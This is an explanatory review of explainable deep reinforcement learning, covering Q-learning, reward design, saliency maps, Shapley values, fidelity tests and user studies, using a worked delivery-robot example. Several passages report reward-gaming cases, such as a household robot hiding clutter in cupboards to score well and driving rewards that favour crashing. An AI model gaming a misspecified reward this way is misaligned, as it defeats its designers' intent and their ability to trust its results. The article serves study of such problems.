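# Explainable deep reinforcement learning: what it aims to deliver and how far it delivers it

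## Reinforcement learning agents and why their decisions are hard to explain

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is a branch of artificial intelligence research that develops ways to make the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning understandable to people. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical score for its actions and gradually shifts towards those that score higher. Such programs have beaten top professionals at Go and poker, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also lists uses in data centres, chip design and the control of fusion plasma. Developers use the same kind of training to teach large language models skills such as mathematics and coding.

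Most of these systems store what they have learned in a deep neural network, which people cannot read directly. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the purpose of XRL as letting researchers, practitioners and end-users understand, validate and refine what an agent has learned. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them.

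### Agents, rewards and Q-values

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes a state, meaning the situation it is in, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards counted for less:

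return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the successive rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards.

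A hypothetical delivery robot shows how these quantities fit together. The robot earns 10 for a delivery, loses 1 for every step and loses 20 for a fall. At a fork, it can take a short route of 3 steps over a ramp, with a 5% chance of a fall, or a long route of 5 safe steps. If it falls, it still completes the delivery. γ is 1, so later rewards count in full.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
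| Delivery | +10 | +10 |
| Steps | −3 | −5 |
| Expected cost of a fall | −1 (5% of 20) | 0 |
| Q-value | 6 | 5 |

The short route has the higher Q-value, so the robot takes it.

The robot has to learn these values from experience. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it corrects its estimate after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is the difference between the old estimate for action a in state s and a newer one, which combines the reward just received with the best Q-value in the next state, s′. The learning rate α sets how far each correction moves the estimate. On the long route, the final step comes to be worth 9, which is the delivery reward minus the penalty for one step. The step before it comes to be worth 8, and the values continue to fall by 1 per step back to the fork, where the route is worth 5.

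A table can hold the Q-values of a robot with two routes, but an agent whose state is a camera image has too many possible states for a table. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values or choose actions even in states that don't exactly match any from training. Two widely used algorithms are Deep Q-Network (DQN), whose network outputs a Q-value for each action, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), whose network represents the policy itself.

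### Difficulties that a classifier does not pose

Deep reinforcement learning agents are hard to explain partly because they use neural networks, which are opaque. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph, are hard to explain for the same underlying reason. Some methods built for classifiers therefore work on agents with little change, but they leave much unexplained because an agent's decisions have causes that a classifier's do not.

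One reason an agent's decisions are hard to explain is the delay between an action and its payoff. A classifier's answer depends on its current input and the network's parameters. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a warehouse robot crossing an empty stretch of floor. An onlooker cannot understand the movement without knowing that the robot is heading for an empty shelf. An action can also depend on past events. In a small grid world that Gajcin and Dusparic use, an agent turns right because it picked up a blue key some moves earlier and now needs the blue lock. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) treats this dependence on time as what distinguishes explainable reinforcement learning from the explanation of other machine learning.

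Delay also makes it hard to tell which action deserves the credit for a result. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe the problem as separating lucky outcomes from those that good decisions produced. The delivery robot is a simple example. Its short route returns 6 on average, but nineteen trips in twenty return 7 and the other returns −13. Someone who watches a few successful deliveries will overrate the route, and someone who sees the fall will think the robot is defective.

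The Q-value averages over these possibilities but doesn't preserve the reasons behind them. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) considers a robot that loses reward near a staircase and so learns to go another way. After training, the policy contains no record of the stairs, only the information that some actions have lower expected returns than others. Similarly, an ordinary agent would keep only the bottom row of the table above. Reward decomposition, one of the methods that Gajcin and Dusparic review, also keeps the other rows by learning a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The decision can then be explained as a trade-off, in which the short route saves two steps but the risk of falling lowers its expected return by 1.

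Another difficulty is that rewards specify the agent's goal only indirectly. A classifier usually learns from examples labelled with the right answer, but the robot is never given the right route. Its designer picks three numbers, and the route follows from them. Suppose the penalty for a fall should have been 60 rather than 20, to account for repairs and broken parcels. The short route is then worth 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 and the long route is still worth 5, so the robot should take the long one. Its choice of the short route was still correct under the rewards it was given. An explanation that reported "6 against 5" would be accurate, but it would not show that the figure of 20 was wrong.

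Dharna and colleagues illustrate the same gap with the example of a household robot. Its designer wants a clean house with everything in its place, but the reward measures only visible clutter, so the robot can score well by hiding things in the wrong cupboards.

Some published reward functions penalize crashes too lightly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined reward functions from research papers on self-driving cars. For nine of them, it could compare the return for a car that stays parked with the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

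Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better option. The same calculation shows how much risk the delivery robot's reward function allows. The short route is the better option until the chance of a fall reaches 10% with a penalty of 20, or about 3.3% with a penalty of 60. None of the nine reward functions in the driving papers required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

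If crashes are penalised too heavily, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move, which is an argument for lenient penalties. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it as the driving improves, without misstating how bad a crash is. In practice, designers often set the numbers by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the rewards this way until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory. A penalty of 20 for a fall may therefore be the figure that made training work, rather than anyone's estimate of how bad a fall is.

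The agent's own choices also affect which states it encounters. A classifier normally learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas an agent collects its data as it acts. Once the delivery robot estimates that the short route is better, it mostly stops taking the long one and learns little more about it. If a few unlucky falls early in training had pushed its estimate for the short route below 5, the robot would have settled on the long route, and the error could persist unless the algorithm forced it to keep exploring. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a circular dependency, in which experience shapes the policy and the policy shapes the next batch of experience. This makes explanation harder because several methods designed for classifiers use the training set, and Gajcin and Dusparic note that reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of one.

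It is less clear how much the circularity matters in practice. Hu and colleagues warned that ignoring it could produce errors that compound exponentially over training. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, measured it in *RL-IF*. They estimated how removing one piece of experience would change the trained agent, first counting only its direct effect on the agent's parameters, then adding its effect on the data collected later. They checked the estimates by retraining without parts of the data and collecting new experience each time. On two simulated walking robots, the rank correlation between estimate and result was 0.191 and 0.218 without the effect on later data, and 0.192 and 0.218 with it. Including that effect barely changed the correlations, but the test covered only two rounds of training, and correlations of about 0.2 are modest. Looking further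 ahead did matter in a simulated moon landing, where some pieces of experience that seemed harmful within a single round turned out to help in the long run.

### Post-hoc explanations and interpretable policies

Suppose the delivery robot's policy is a neural network that takes in camera images. An engineer can try to explain the trained network without changing it, for example by masking the ramp in the image and checking whether the robot still turns towards it. This gives a post-hoc explanation, an explanation produced after training for a policy that people cannot read directly. Another post-hoc approach is to train a readable surrogate policy that imitates the network.

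Instead of using an opaque network, the engineer could train an interpretable policy from the start, such as a small decision tree, a set of rules or a short program that people can read. At the fork, the agent would need only one rule, which is to take the short route if the chance of a fall is below 10%. The policy is its own explanation, so there is no need to check whether the two match, as there is with a surrogate. The rule would still depend on the penalty of 20, and a readable policy can still be a bad one, although people can spot that more easily.

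Among the works that Saulières classifies, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 learn a surrogate. Researchers disagree about how much performance is lost by making a policy readable. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a decision tree that imitated a trained network in a Mario game but could not match its performance. Deeper trees scored better but were harder to follow. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that designers should not assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when they choose an approach. The Mario result does not contradict this, because the performance of a tree that imitates a network badly may be poor evidence of how well a tree trained on the task itself would perform.

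Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that at this fork on this trip, the expected return was 6 for the short route and 5 for the long one. A global explanation covers the whole policy, for example that wherever the robot has a choice of routes, it accepts a risk of falling if the steps saved are worth more than 20 times that risk. A local explanation would satisfy somebody who wondered about a particular trip, but a building manager deciding whether to use the robot on a new floor would need a global one.

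Some questions fall between local and global explanation. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of requests with the same song. A local explanation doesn't help, because any single choice of that song may be reasonable. A global explanation also covers everything else the recommender does, nearly all of which is irrelevant. The user needs an explanation of a pattern that recurs across many episodes, but Rachum and colleagues found no existing method that lets a user specify such a pattern and ask for the reason behind it.

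### Four levels of explanation

Cheng and colleagues sort XRL methods into four levels, according to where they look for an explanation.

- Input features: these methods identify the parts of the agent's observation that most affect its choice. An example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights those parts, which for the delivery robot might light up the ramp.
- States in an episode: these methods look for critical states, the moments at which the agent's choice strongly affects the final return. StateMask, for instance, trains a second network to find the steps at which the agent could act at random with little effect on the final reward, and treats the remaining steps as critical.
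- Training data: these methods trace behaviour back to the experience that produced it. When Hu and colleagues did this for an agent learning to cross a frozen lake in a simple game, the most harmful records were ones in which the algorithm had badly misjudged an action, often scoring a poor move as a good one.
- The model itself: these methods make the policy's own workings readable. A decision tree is the usual example, since anyone can follow its branches from the state to the action.

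Cheng and colleagues' scheme is one of several. Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys and grouped the papers by what each method explains. They counted 192 papers that explain a whole policy, 105 that explain a single action, 17 that explain how the policy was learned, and 11 that explain a particular sequence of events. Only 3 explain what the agent is optimising, which is the kind of explanation that would reveal that the fall had been given the wrong penalty.

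## What explanations are meant to achieve, and what published studies measure

Cheng and colleagues want XRL to help people understand, validate and refine a policy. They also expect transparency to make AI systems safer and more ethically aligned. Understanding, validating and refining are all things that people do, so researchers should be able to observe whether an explanation helps. Cheng and colleagues do not give a test for each of the three aims, but tests could be based on the delivery robot example.

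### Understanding, validating and refining a policy

A person who understands a policy should be able to predict what the agent will do in situations they have not seen it handle. Suppose the robot, still with a penalty of 20 for a fall, must choose between a short route over the ramp and a long route worth 5. If the ramp carries an 8% chance of a fall, the short route is worth 10 − 3 − 1.6 = 5.4, so the robot takes it. At 12%, the short route is worth only 4.6, so the robot goes the long way. Someone who has only noticed that the robot tends to take short routes will get the 12% case wrong. An explanation has improved understanding if people who receive it predict such cases more accurately than people who only watched the robot.

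Validation means deciding whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable, which requires a standard from outside the agent. If the penalty for a fall should be 60, the robot should not use the ramp at 8%, but a person could predict that it will and still not notice the mistake. In a suitable test, people would examine several agents, some with known faults, and decide which ones to approve. Researchers would need to count the sound agents that people rejected as well as the faulty ones, because an explanation that made people suspicious of every agent would also lead them to reject many faulty ones.

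For an explanation to help refine a policy, a person has to use it to change something, such as the reward or the training data, and the agent has to improve as a result. The natural comparison is an agent given the same amount of extra training without the explanation. Cheng and colleagues list improved performance as a way to evaluate explanations, but they include automated methods, in which an algorithm identifies critical states and uses them to continue the training. These methods don't require anyone to understand the agent, so if the agent improves, the method has found useful states but may not have given anyone insight.

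Some people want explanations for discovery, a purpose that the three aims don't quite cover. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the uses of explanations, since people might learn something from a program that plays chess better than they do. The evidence for that would be an improvement in their own chess.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

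Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that people are involved throughout reinforcement learning, even when the finished agent works alone. They divide this involvement into four phases and describe the explanations each phase requires.

| Phase | What people do | Who uses the explanations | What the explanations should be like |
|---|---|---|---|
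| Development | Define the problem, the possible actions and the reward function | Reinforcement learning experts | Comparable between versions of the agent; simple for a quick check, exhaustive for a deep one |
| Learning | Give feedback, advice or demonstrations during training | Domain experts and reinforcement learning experts | Clear to domain experts, without interrupting the interaction |
| Evaluation | Test the agent's limits and decide whether it is ready | Domain experts and reinforcement learning experts | A summary of what the agent has learned, even for large models |
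| Deployment | Work with the agent and decide where to use it | End-users | Fast, concise and unobtrusive |

The phases form a cycle, because an evaluation can show that the agent needs more training or that the team defined the problem badly.

People would ask different questions about the delivery robot in each phase. During development, an engineer might ask whether the chosen penalties produce the intended trade-off between speed and falls. During training, a warehouse supervisor who has told the robot to avoid wet ramps would want to know whether the advice changed its policy. During evaluation, the building manager has to decide whether the robot can work on a new floor. Once the robot is in use, somebody standing on the ramp mostly wants to know whether the robot is about to stop.

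The supervisor is what Retzlaff and colleagues call a domain expert, a person who knows the task well but may know little about machine learning. Cheng and colleagues list researchers, practitioners and end-users but do not list domain experts separately, although their role matters a great deal for validation. Domain experts often know best what good behaviour looks like but may be unable to read the explanations that engineers use.

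The measures that Retzlaff and colleagues recommend also change from phase to phase. They recommend fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation matches the agent's real policy, in all four phases. From the learning phase onwards they add relevancy, which is whether the explanation gives its particular audience useful insight. For evaluation and deployment they also add cognitive load, the mental effort an explanation requires. An explanation could therefore do well on every measure they recommend for development and still be too demanding for an end-user.

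People need different explanations partly because they start with different knowledge. Krajna and colleagues borrow the example of a man with lung problems who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows where he lives needs to be told that particles from burning waste can carry carcinogens deep into the lungs. Someone who already knows the danger of incinerators needs only to be told where he lives. Both statements are true, but each explains his illness only to a person who didn't already know it.

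People also want to do different things with an explanation. Cheng and colleagues note that highlighting important features of a game screen may mean little to a user who does not know the game. Critical states can also be hard to interpret, because the user has to look through many frames and work out the strategy that connects them. They recommend explaining the agent's overall strategy to end-users and giving developers a detailed analysis of the network's internal workings. In *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a systematic review of 189 studies, Bekkemoen (2023) similarly concludes that it makes little sense to discuss explainability without naming an audience.

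In practice, the audience for explanations has often been the researchers themselves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* repeats a criticism by Miller and colleagues that AI researchers tend to build explanations from their own perspective, which leads mostly to debugging tools. That is reasonable if the tools are for developers, but it gives little reason to expect them to help anyone else.

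### What practitioners asked for

Few researchers seem to have asked users of XRL what they want from it. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, interviewed ten practitioners who often used XRL in their work. Their fields were recommender systems, game AI, reinforcement learning research, wind farm control and autonomous driving. In 30-minute video calls, the practitioners discussed why they used XRL, which methods they used, what they thought of them and what they would improve. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, then reconciled their findings.

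Wu and colleagues identified three goals in the answers. One was to detect abnormal decisions, a form of validation. The practitioners usually looked for actions that seemed irrational, but one pointed out that an odd action may be a mistake or correct for reasons too sophisticated to see. Another practitioner's solution was to check whether the agent had a persuasive reason. This would work only if the reason given were the agent's real one, since a bad decision can also come with a persuasive explanation.

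Another goal, corresponding to refinement, was to find an agent's limitations and design a better one. A developer of self-driving software described a car that kept colliding with others at roundabouts. The explanations indicated that the system was treating the roundabout as an intersection and looking for traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another practitioner used saliency maps on an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II and found that it was focusing on irrelevant background. The practitioner suspected a misleading reward, changed the algorithm and reported that the change worked. Both accounts are recollections from interviews, and neither compares what the developers found with what they would have found without the explanations.

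The remaining goal was to help end-users trust the agent to the right degree. One participant imagined a car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses the road. The driver needs to know whether the car has calculated that a collision is impossible or has failed to detect the pedestrian. Another participant said that people could override a decision when the agent had no reasonable explanation for it.

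The practitioners had plenty of complaints about existing tools, which Wu and colleagues grouped into four pitfalls:

- Simplism: the explanation leaves out the agent's reasoning. One participant said that the explanations were "just repeating what the agent has done". Another had used a decision tree as a surrogate policy, and it produced statements such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B" for simple actions and obviously wrong explanations for sophisticated ones.
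- Parochialism: the method works only in some situations. One participant's tool coped with the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* but not with every game.
- Subjectivism: the explanation is inconsistent with what the agent does. Wu and colleagues attribute this to methods that learn from explanations written by human observers, who describe how the behaviour looks to them.
- Formalism: the explanation is so abstract or mathematical that it takes too much effort to understand.

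Correcting simplism can make formalism worse, as with the deeper trees for the Mario game. A developer and an end-user might therefore reasonably prefer different trees for the same agent.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common each need is, though they can reveal needs that researchers had missed. Everyone in the sample used XRL frequently, which excludes developers who had tried it and given up or had never seen a use for it. The account of end-users' needs is also second-hand, from people who build systems for them. Wu and colleagues later designed an explanation tool around the four pitfalls, so they had some interest in finding problems that a new tool could solve.

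### Measuring what people can do with an explanation

Researchers often evaluate an explanation by asking people whether they found it clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such answers show people's opinions but not whether the explanation was useful. The answers may also depend on who takes part and how the researchers word the questions. Gyevnar and Towers still see a place for opinions, such as finding out which format people prefer, but they want researchers to measure behaviour as well.

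They want to measure actionability, which they define as the ability of an explanation to affect or change what people do. Other researchers use the word differently. For Bekkemoen, an actionable explanation contains only things its recipient can adjust. By that definition, "the fall penalty is 20" is actionable for the robot's engineer but not for a passer-by, even if the passer-by reacts by stepping off the ramp.

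An explanation can change people's behaviour without improving it. For example, a false explanation that persuaded a building manager to approve a dangerous robot would have a large effect. Most of the measures that Gyevnar and Towers propose avoid this problem because they have a right answer or a score. The measures cover debugging, which includes checks before deployment and investigations afterwards, and teaming, in which people and agents work together.

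| Purpose | Measure | What researchers record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Next action | How accurately people predict the agent's next action or actions | People may guess correctly, and single actions reveal little about a long task |
| Debugging | Goal | How often people pick the agent's true goal from a list | Researchers must train agents on several reward functions |
| Debugging | Sub-goal | How accurately people predict what the agent will try to achieve next | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
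| Debugging | Counterfactual | Whether people can identify a change in the situation that would alter the agent's choice | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Teaming | Task completion | The score that people and agents achieve | A team may do well without any explanation |
| Teaming | Conflict | How often team members get in each other's way or duplicate work | Conflict is hard to measure |
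| Both | Time taken | How long people need to answer or finish | Times vary for many other reasons |

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate the measures with a small grid world in which soldiers protect farmers from skeletons. A participant might see a soldier near a farmer and two skeletons and have to predict the soldier's next move. In the goal test, the participant chooses between possible goals, such as protecting the farmer, killing skeletons and dying as soon as possible. The test includes strange options because an agent's real goal may look irrational to people.

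Researchers can't use a test to evaluate explanations that give away its answer. If an explanation mentions the agent's next action, people asked to predict that action can repeat what they just read. The same problem arises when people are asked to identify the agent's goal and the explanation describes it.

Most of the debugging measures test understanding by having people predict the agent's choices, and none has people find or repair a fault. The goal test comes closest to validation. Suppose researchers trained one delivery robot with a fall penalty of 20 and another with 60, then asked people which was which. Both robots would take the short route at forks where the chance of a fall was below about 3.3%, and the long route where it was above about 10%, so they would behave differently only between those values. Someone who watched a few trips might never see such a fork, so an explanation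 that helped people tell the robots apart would give them information they needed to judge the penalty.

### Defining the behaviour to be explained

All these tests assume that researchers know what the explanation is supposed to explain. Rachum and colleagues argue that XRL researchers have never settled what "behaviour" means. Many promise to explain an agent's behaviour, but some use the word to mean the whole policy, and none of the papers Rachum and colleagues reviewed defines it formally. This makes methods hard to compare, since two explanations of a robot's "behaviour" may concern different things.

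Their own definition starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described behaviours as tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. From this they derive four properties: a behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, can be stronger or weaker, and is limited to particular situations or kinds of action. Their example is a warehouse robot that "plays chicken" by moving too fast towards human workers. This behaviour consists of speeding up, recurs on many separate occasions, may happen more or less often, and has nothing to do with how the robot stacks boxes.

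They then define a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a number:

m: Π → ℝ

Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. The larger m(π) is, the more strongly the policy π exhibits the behaviour. In their practical examples, Rachum and colleagues fix a set of situations D in advance and average some feature of the policy's choices over it:

m(π) = average of f(π, o) over the situations o in D

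For the delivery robot, D could contain 100 forks with the usual two routes, all with a chance of a fall above 3.3%. With a penalty of 60, the long route would be the right choice at all of them. Let f be the probability that the robot takes the short route. If the chance of a fall is below 10% at 60 of the forks, the current robot takes the short route at those 60 and the long route at the other 40, so m is 0.6. The vague question of why the robot is reckless becomes why m is 0.6 and not 0. If the engineer raised the penalty to 60 and retrained the robot successfully, m would fall to 0.

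Since D is fixed, calculating m requires no new episodes. When the policy is a neural network and f is suitably smooth, researchers can also calculate how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect m. They can use this to investigate which training experiences strengthened the behaviour. Rachum and colleagues outline how three existing methods could explain a behaviour measure, including the one that Hu and colleagues used to trace behaviour to training data. They implemented none of the adaptations, although they released a driving simulator for the purpose.

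The definition is broad enough to include even the expected return, which is a function from policies to numbers, so the main difficulty is choosing a useful measure. In complicated settings, several measures may be plausible versions of the same behaviour. The choice of D also matters, because a set without wet ramps can't be used to measure how the robot treats them. Measures of this kind deliberately leave out consequences. A value of 0.6 describes how often the robot chooses the ramp, but a building manager would also need to know how often it falls.

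### How often researchers evaluate explanations with people

Saulières identified 238 papers that belong directly to XRL. Of these, 55 (23%) evaluated their method with a user study, and 55 (23%) compared its explanations with those of another XRL method. Saulières does not report how many papers did both, but at least 128, more than half, did neither.

Saulières also counted 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences of actions. These counts total 279, more than the 238 papers, so they cannot be a simple division of the same set. Sorting works into these categories also takes some judgement. A decision tree can explain a single action, but Saulières counts it as an explanation of the policy because the readable policy is the main product. Such choices are less likely to account for the small number of works on sequences. Saulières suggests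 that researchers have followed work on classifiers, which mostly explains either one decision or the whole model.

Saulières started from 12 earlier surveys, then added papers cited by the works in those surveys and others from a Google Scholar search. The collection ends in 2024, so the counts leave out work from 2025 and 2026. They reflect one author's classification of a large but not random collection, and they don't measure whether the explanations worked. A method without a user study may be excellent, and a later paper may have tested it.

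Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) reported similar results in an earlier survey, also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They selected 49 of 92 candidate papers as a representative sample, and 12 of the 49 (24%) included user studies. The two surveys are not fully independent, which weakens the confirmation. Saulières used the 2024 version of their survey as one of the 12 starting points, and cites it to support both complaints, that too few papers compare methods and that too few include user studies.

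Saulières's count of 55 user studies also combines very different kinds of evidence, because an online study of a game and a trial with doctors would each count as one. Bekkemoen describes a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim that separates three levels of evaluation. At the cheapest level, researchers calculate properties such as fidelity without involving anyone else. At the next, they test people on simplified tasks, for example by asking online participants questions about a game. At the most expensive level, they test the intended users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.

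The studies also differ in what they measure. Milani and colleagues criticize some for measuring whether people believe an explanation is useful without checking whether it is useful and accurate. They are especially wary of methods that produce plausible reasons after the fact, because these can increase trust in an agent without reflecting how it makes decisions. Gyevnar and Towers report that XRL researchers overwhelmingly prefer to measure fidelity and task performance, and that those who involve people commonly rely on participants' opinions.

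Saulières thinks every XRL method should undergo at least a user study. That seems right for methods meant to help people, but it is less obvious for a method that only chooses states for automatic retraining. Comparing such a method with other ways of choosing states would be more informative. Milani and colleagues propose two kinds of benchmark that would make comparisons easier. One would compare explanations of the same type, such as decision trees, on a standard set of tasks. The other would allow any type of explanation and score how well it served a particular purpose, such as helping people predict what the agent would do.

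## Computational tests of whether an explanation matches the agent

An explanation can persuade people and still misdescribe the agent, so researchers need tests that don't depend on people's reactions. A computer can run such tests by changing what the agent sees or by comparing the agent's actions with those the explanation predicts. Many of these tests concern saliency maps.

### How saliency maps are made

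Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play games for the Atari 2600, an old console that researchers often use as a test bed. Their method blurs one small patch of the screen at a time and measures how much the network's output changes:

1. Give the network the current frame and record its score for each action. The network later converts these scores into probabilities.
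2. Blur a small round patch of the frame. In *Pong*, for example, blurring the ball makes its position uncertain without adding a new shape to the screen.
3. Give the network the blurred frame and record the new scores.
4. Take half the squared distance between the old scores and the new ones. This is the saliency of the patch.
5. Repeat with patches centred on every fifth pixel in each direction, then enlarge the results to cover the whole screen.

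Suppose an agent has two actions, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and blurring a patch changes them to 1.2 and 1.1. The saliency of the patch is:

½ [(2.0 − 1.2)² + (1.0 − 1.1)²] = ½ (0.64 + 0.01) = 0.325

Greydanus and colleagues make a second map in the same way from the network's estimate of the future return.

The formula adds up the changes in all the actions' scores, including changes that don't affect the choice. Suppose blurring a different patch lowers both scores by 0.8, to 1.2 and 0.2. Its saliency is 0.64, almost twice as high. But the gap between the scores is still 1.0, and the probabilities depend only on the gap, so the agent behaves as before. The map would be brightest at a patch that has no influence on the decision.

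Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid this problem. It starts from the agent's Q-values and converts them into relative preferences, which add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Here â is the action the agent chose, and the sum covers all the actions. SARFA then calculates Δp, the amount by which P(s, â) falls when something disturbs the input. If the scores above are Q-values, the first patch lowers P(s, â) from 0.731 to 0.525, so Δp is 0.206. For the second patch, Δp is 0. Δp measures what Puri and colleagues call specificity.

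They also want a map to ignore features that mainly affect the other actions, a property they call relevance. SARFA compares the relative preferences among those other actions before and after the disturbance, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, D. It converts D into a similarity score, K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if nothing has changed and approaches 0 as the difference grows. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

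S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

With two actions there is only one alternative, so K is 1. The first patch gets a saliency of 0.34 and the second gets 0.

Puri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap two black pieces. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move, so older methods highlight it. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move more attractive. SARFA gives the queen and the pawn low scores.

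Three expert players marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than maps from two older methods did. However, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out that this comparison measures agreement with human reasoning. If a program found the right move for a strange reason, an accurate map would not match the experts' choices.

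### Shapley values for agents

A method that disturbs one patch at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Shapley values take combinations into account. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. For an agent, the players are the features of the state:

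φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(C and i) − v(C)]

Here C is the set of features already known when feature i is added, and v is whatever the explanation is meant to account for.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that the choice of v changes what the Shapley values mean. In one example, a grid of four squares, the best action is always to go north, and the expected return is 8 from each lower square and 9 from each upper square. If v is the return predicted by the agent's value function, it is 8.5, the average, when neither coordinate is known. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not the horizontal coordinate is already known, so the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5. Yet the agent would still go north and collect 8 without knowing its position. Earlier researchers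 had applied Shapley values to value functions in this way, and Beechey and colleagues argue that the results had no meaningful relation to the agent's behaviour or performance.

Shapley values can also explain an agent's choice of action, but a feature that influences the action may not improve the agent's performance. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent at a junction where both turnings lead to equally short routes. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't, so the sign determines the turn but contributes nothing to performance.

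One method explains an agent's performance by hiding some features from the agent and measuring the return. The agent acts as it would on average across all the states consistent with the features it can still see. In a taxi game, the passenger's destination had a negative value before the passenger had been picked up, because an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location was more likely to drive to the destination first.

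The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so a Minesweeper board with 16 squares has 65,536. Beechey and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for small problems like this one, but larger problems require approximations. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) unifies explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Readers still have to interpret even exact values, and Beechey and colleagues warn that any account of why a feature contributed a certain amount is a hypothesis that people should test before acting on it.

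### Fidelity and the removal test

To measure the fidelity of a surrogate policy, researchers usually calculate how often it chooses the same action as the agent. *ReShap* (2026) uses this definition:

fidelity = states in which both policies choose the same action / all states tested

The share of states in which a surrogate matches the agent can be misleading when one action is much more common than the others. In a research version of *Flappy Bird*, the agent flaps about once for every ten times it does nothing. A surrogate that never flapped would match it in about 91% of states but would soon hit the ground. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) usefully reports recall as well as accuracy when it compares written rules with an agent's recorded actions. Recall for flapping is the share of the agent's flaps that the rules predict, and it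 would be zero for this surrogate.

A saliency map doesn't predict an action, so researchers need a different test. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual one, in which researchers disturb the features that the explanation marks as important and measure how much the agent's performance drops. If the explanation matches the agent, performance should drop more than it does when they disturb an equal number of other features. The same approach works for explanations that identify critical states or influential training data.

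Suppose the delivery robot always takes the short route, and two saliency maps disagree about which parts of its camera image matter. Map A marks five patches showing the ramp, and map B marks five patches showing the ceiling lights. An engineer blurs each set in turn, then five patches chosen at random, and records the results over many trips:

| Patches blurred | Chance of a fall | Average return | Loss of return |
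|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6.0 | |
| Map A: the ramp | 30% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Map B: the ceiling lights | 6% | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Random patches | 7% | 5.6 | 0.4 |

Map A passes the test, and map B does worse than chance. The random patches are essential because if blurring any five patches made the robot lose 5 points, map A's result would show only that the robot performs badly on blurred images.

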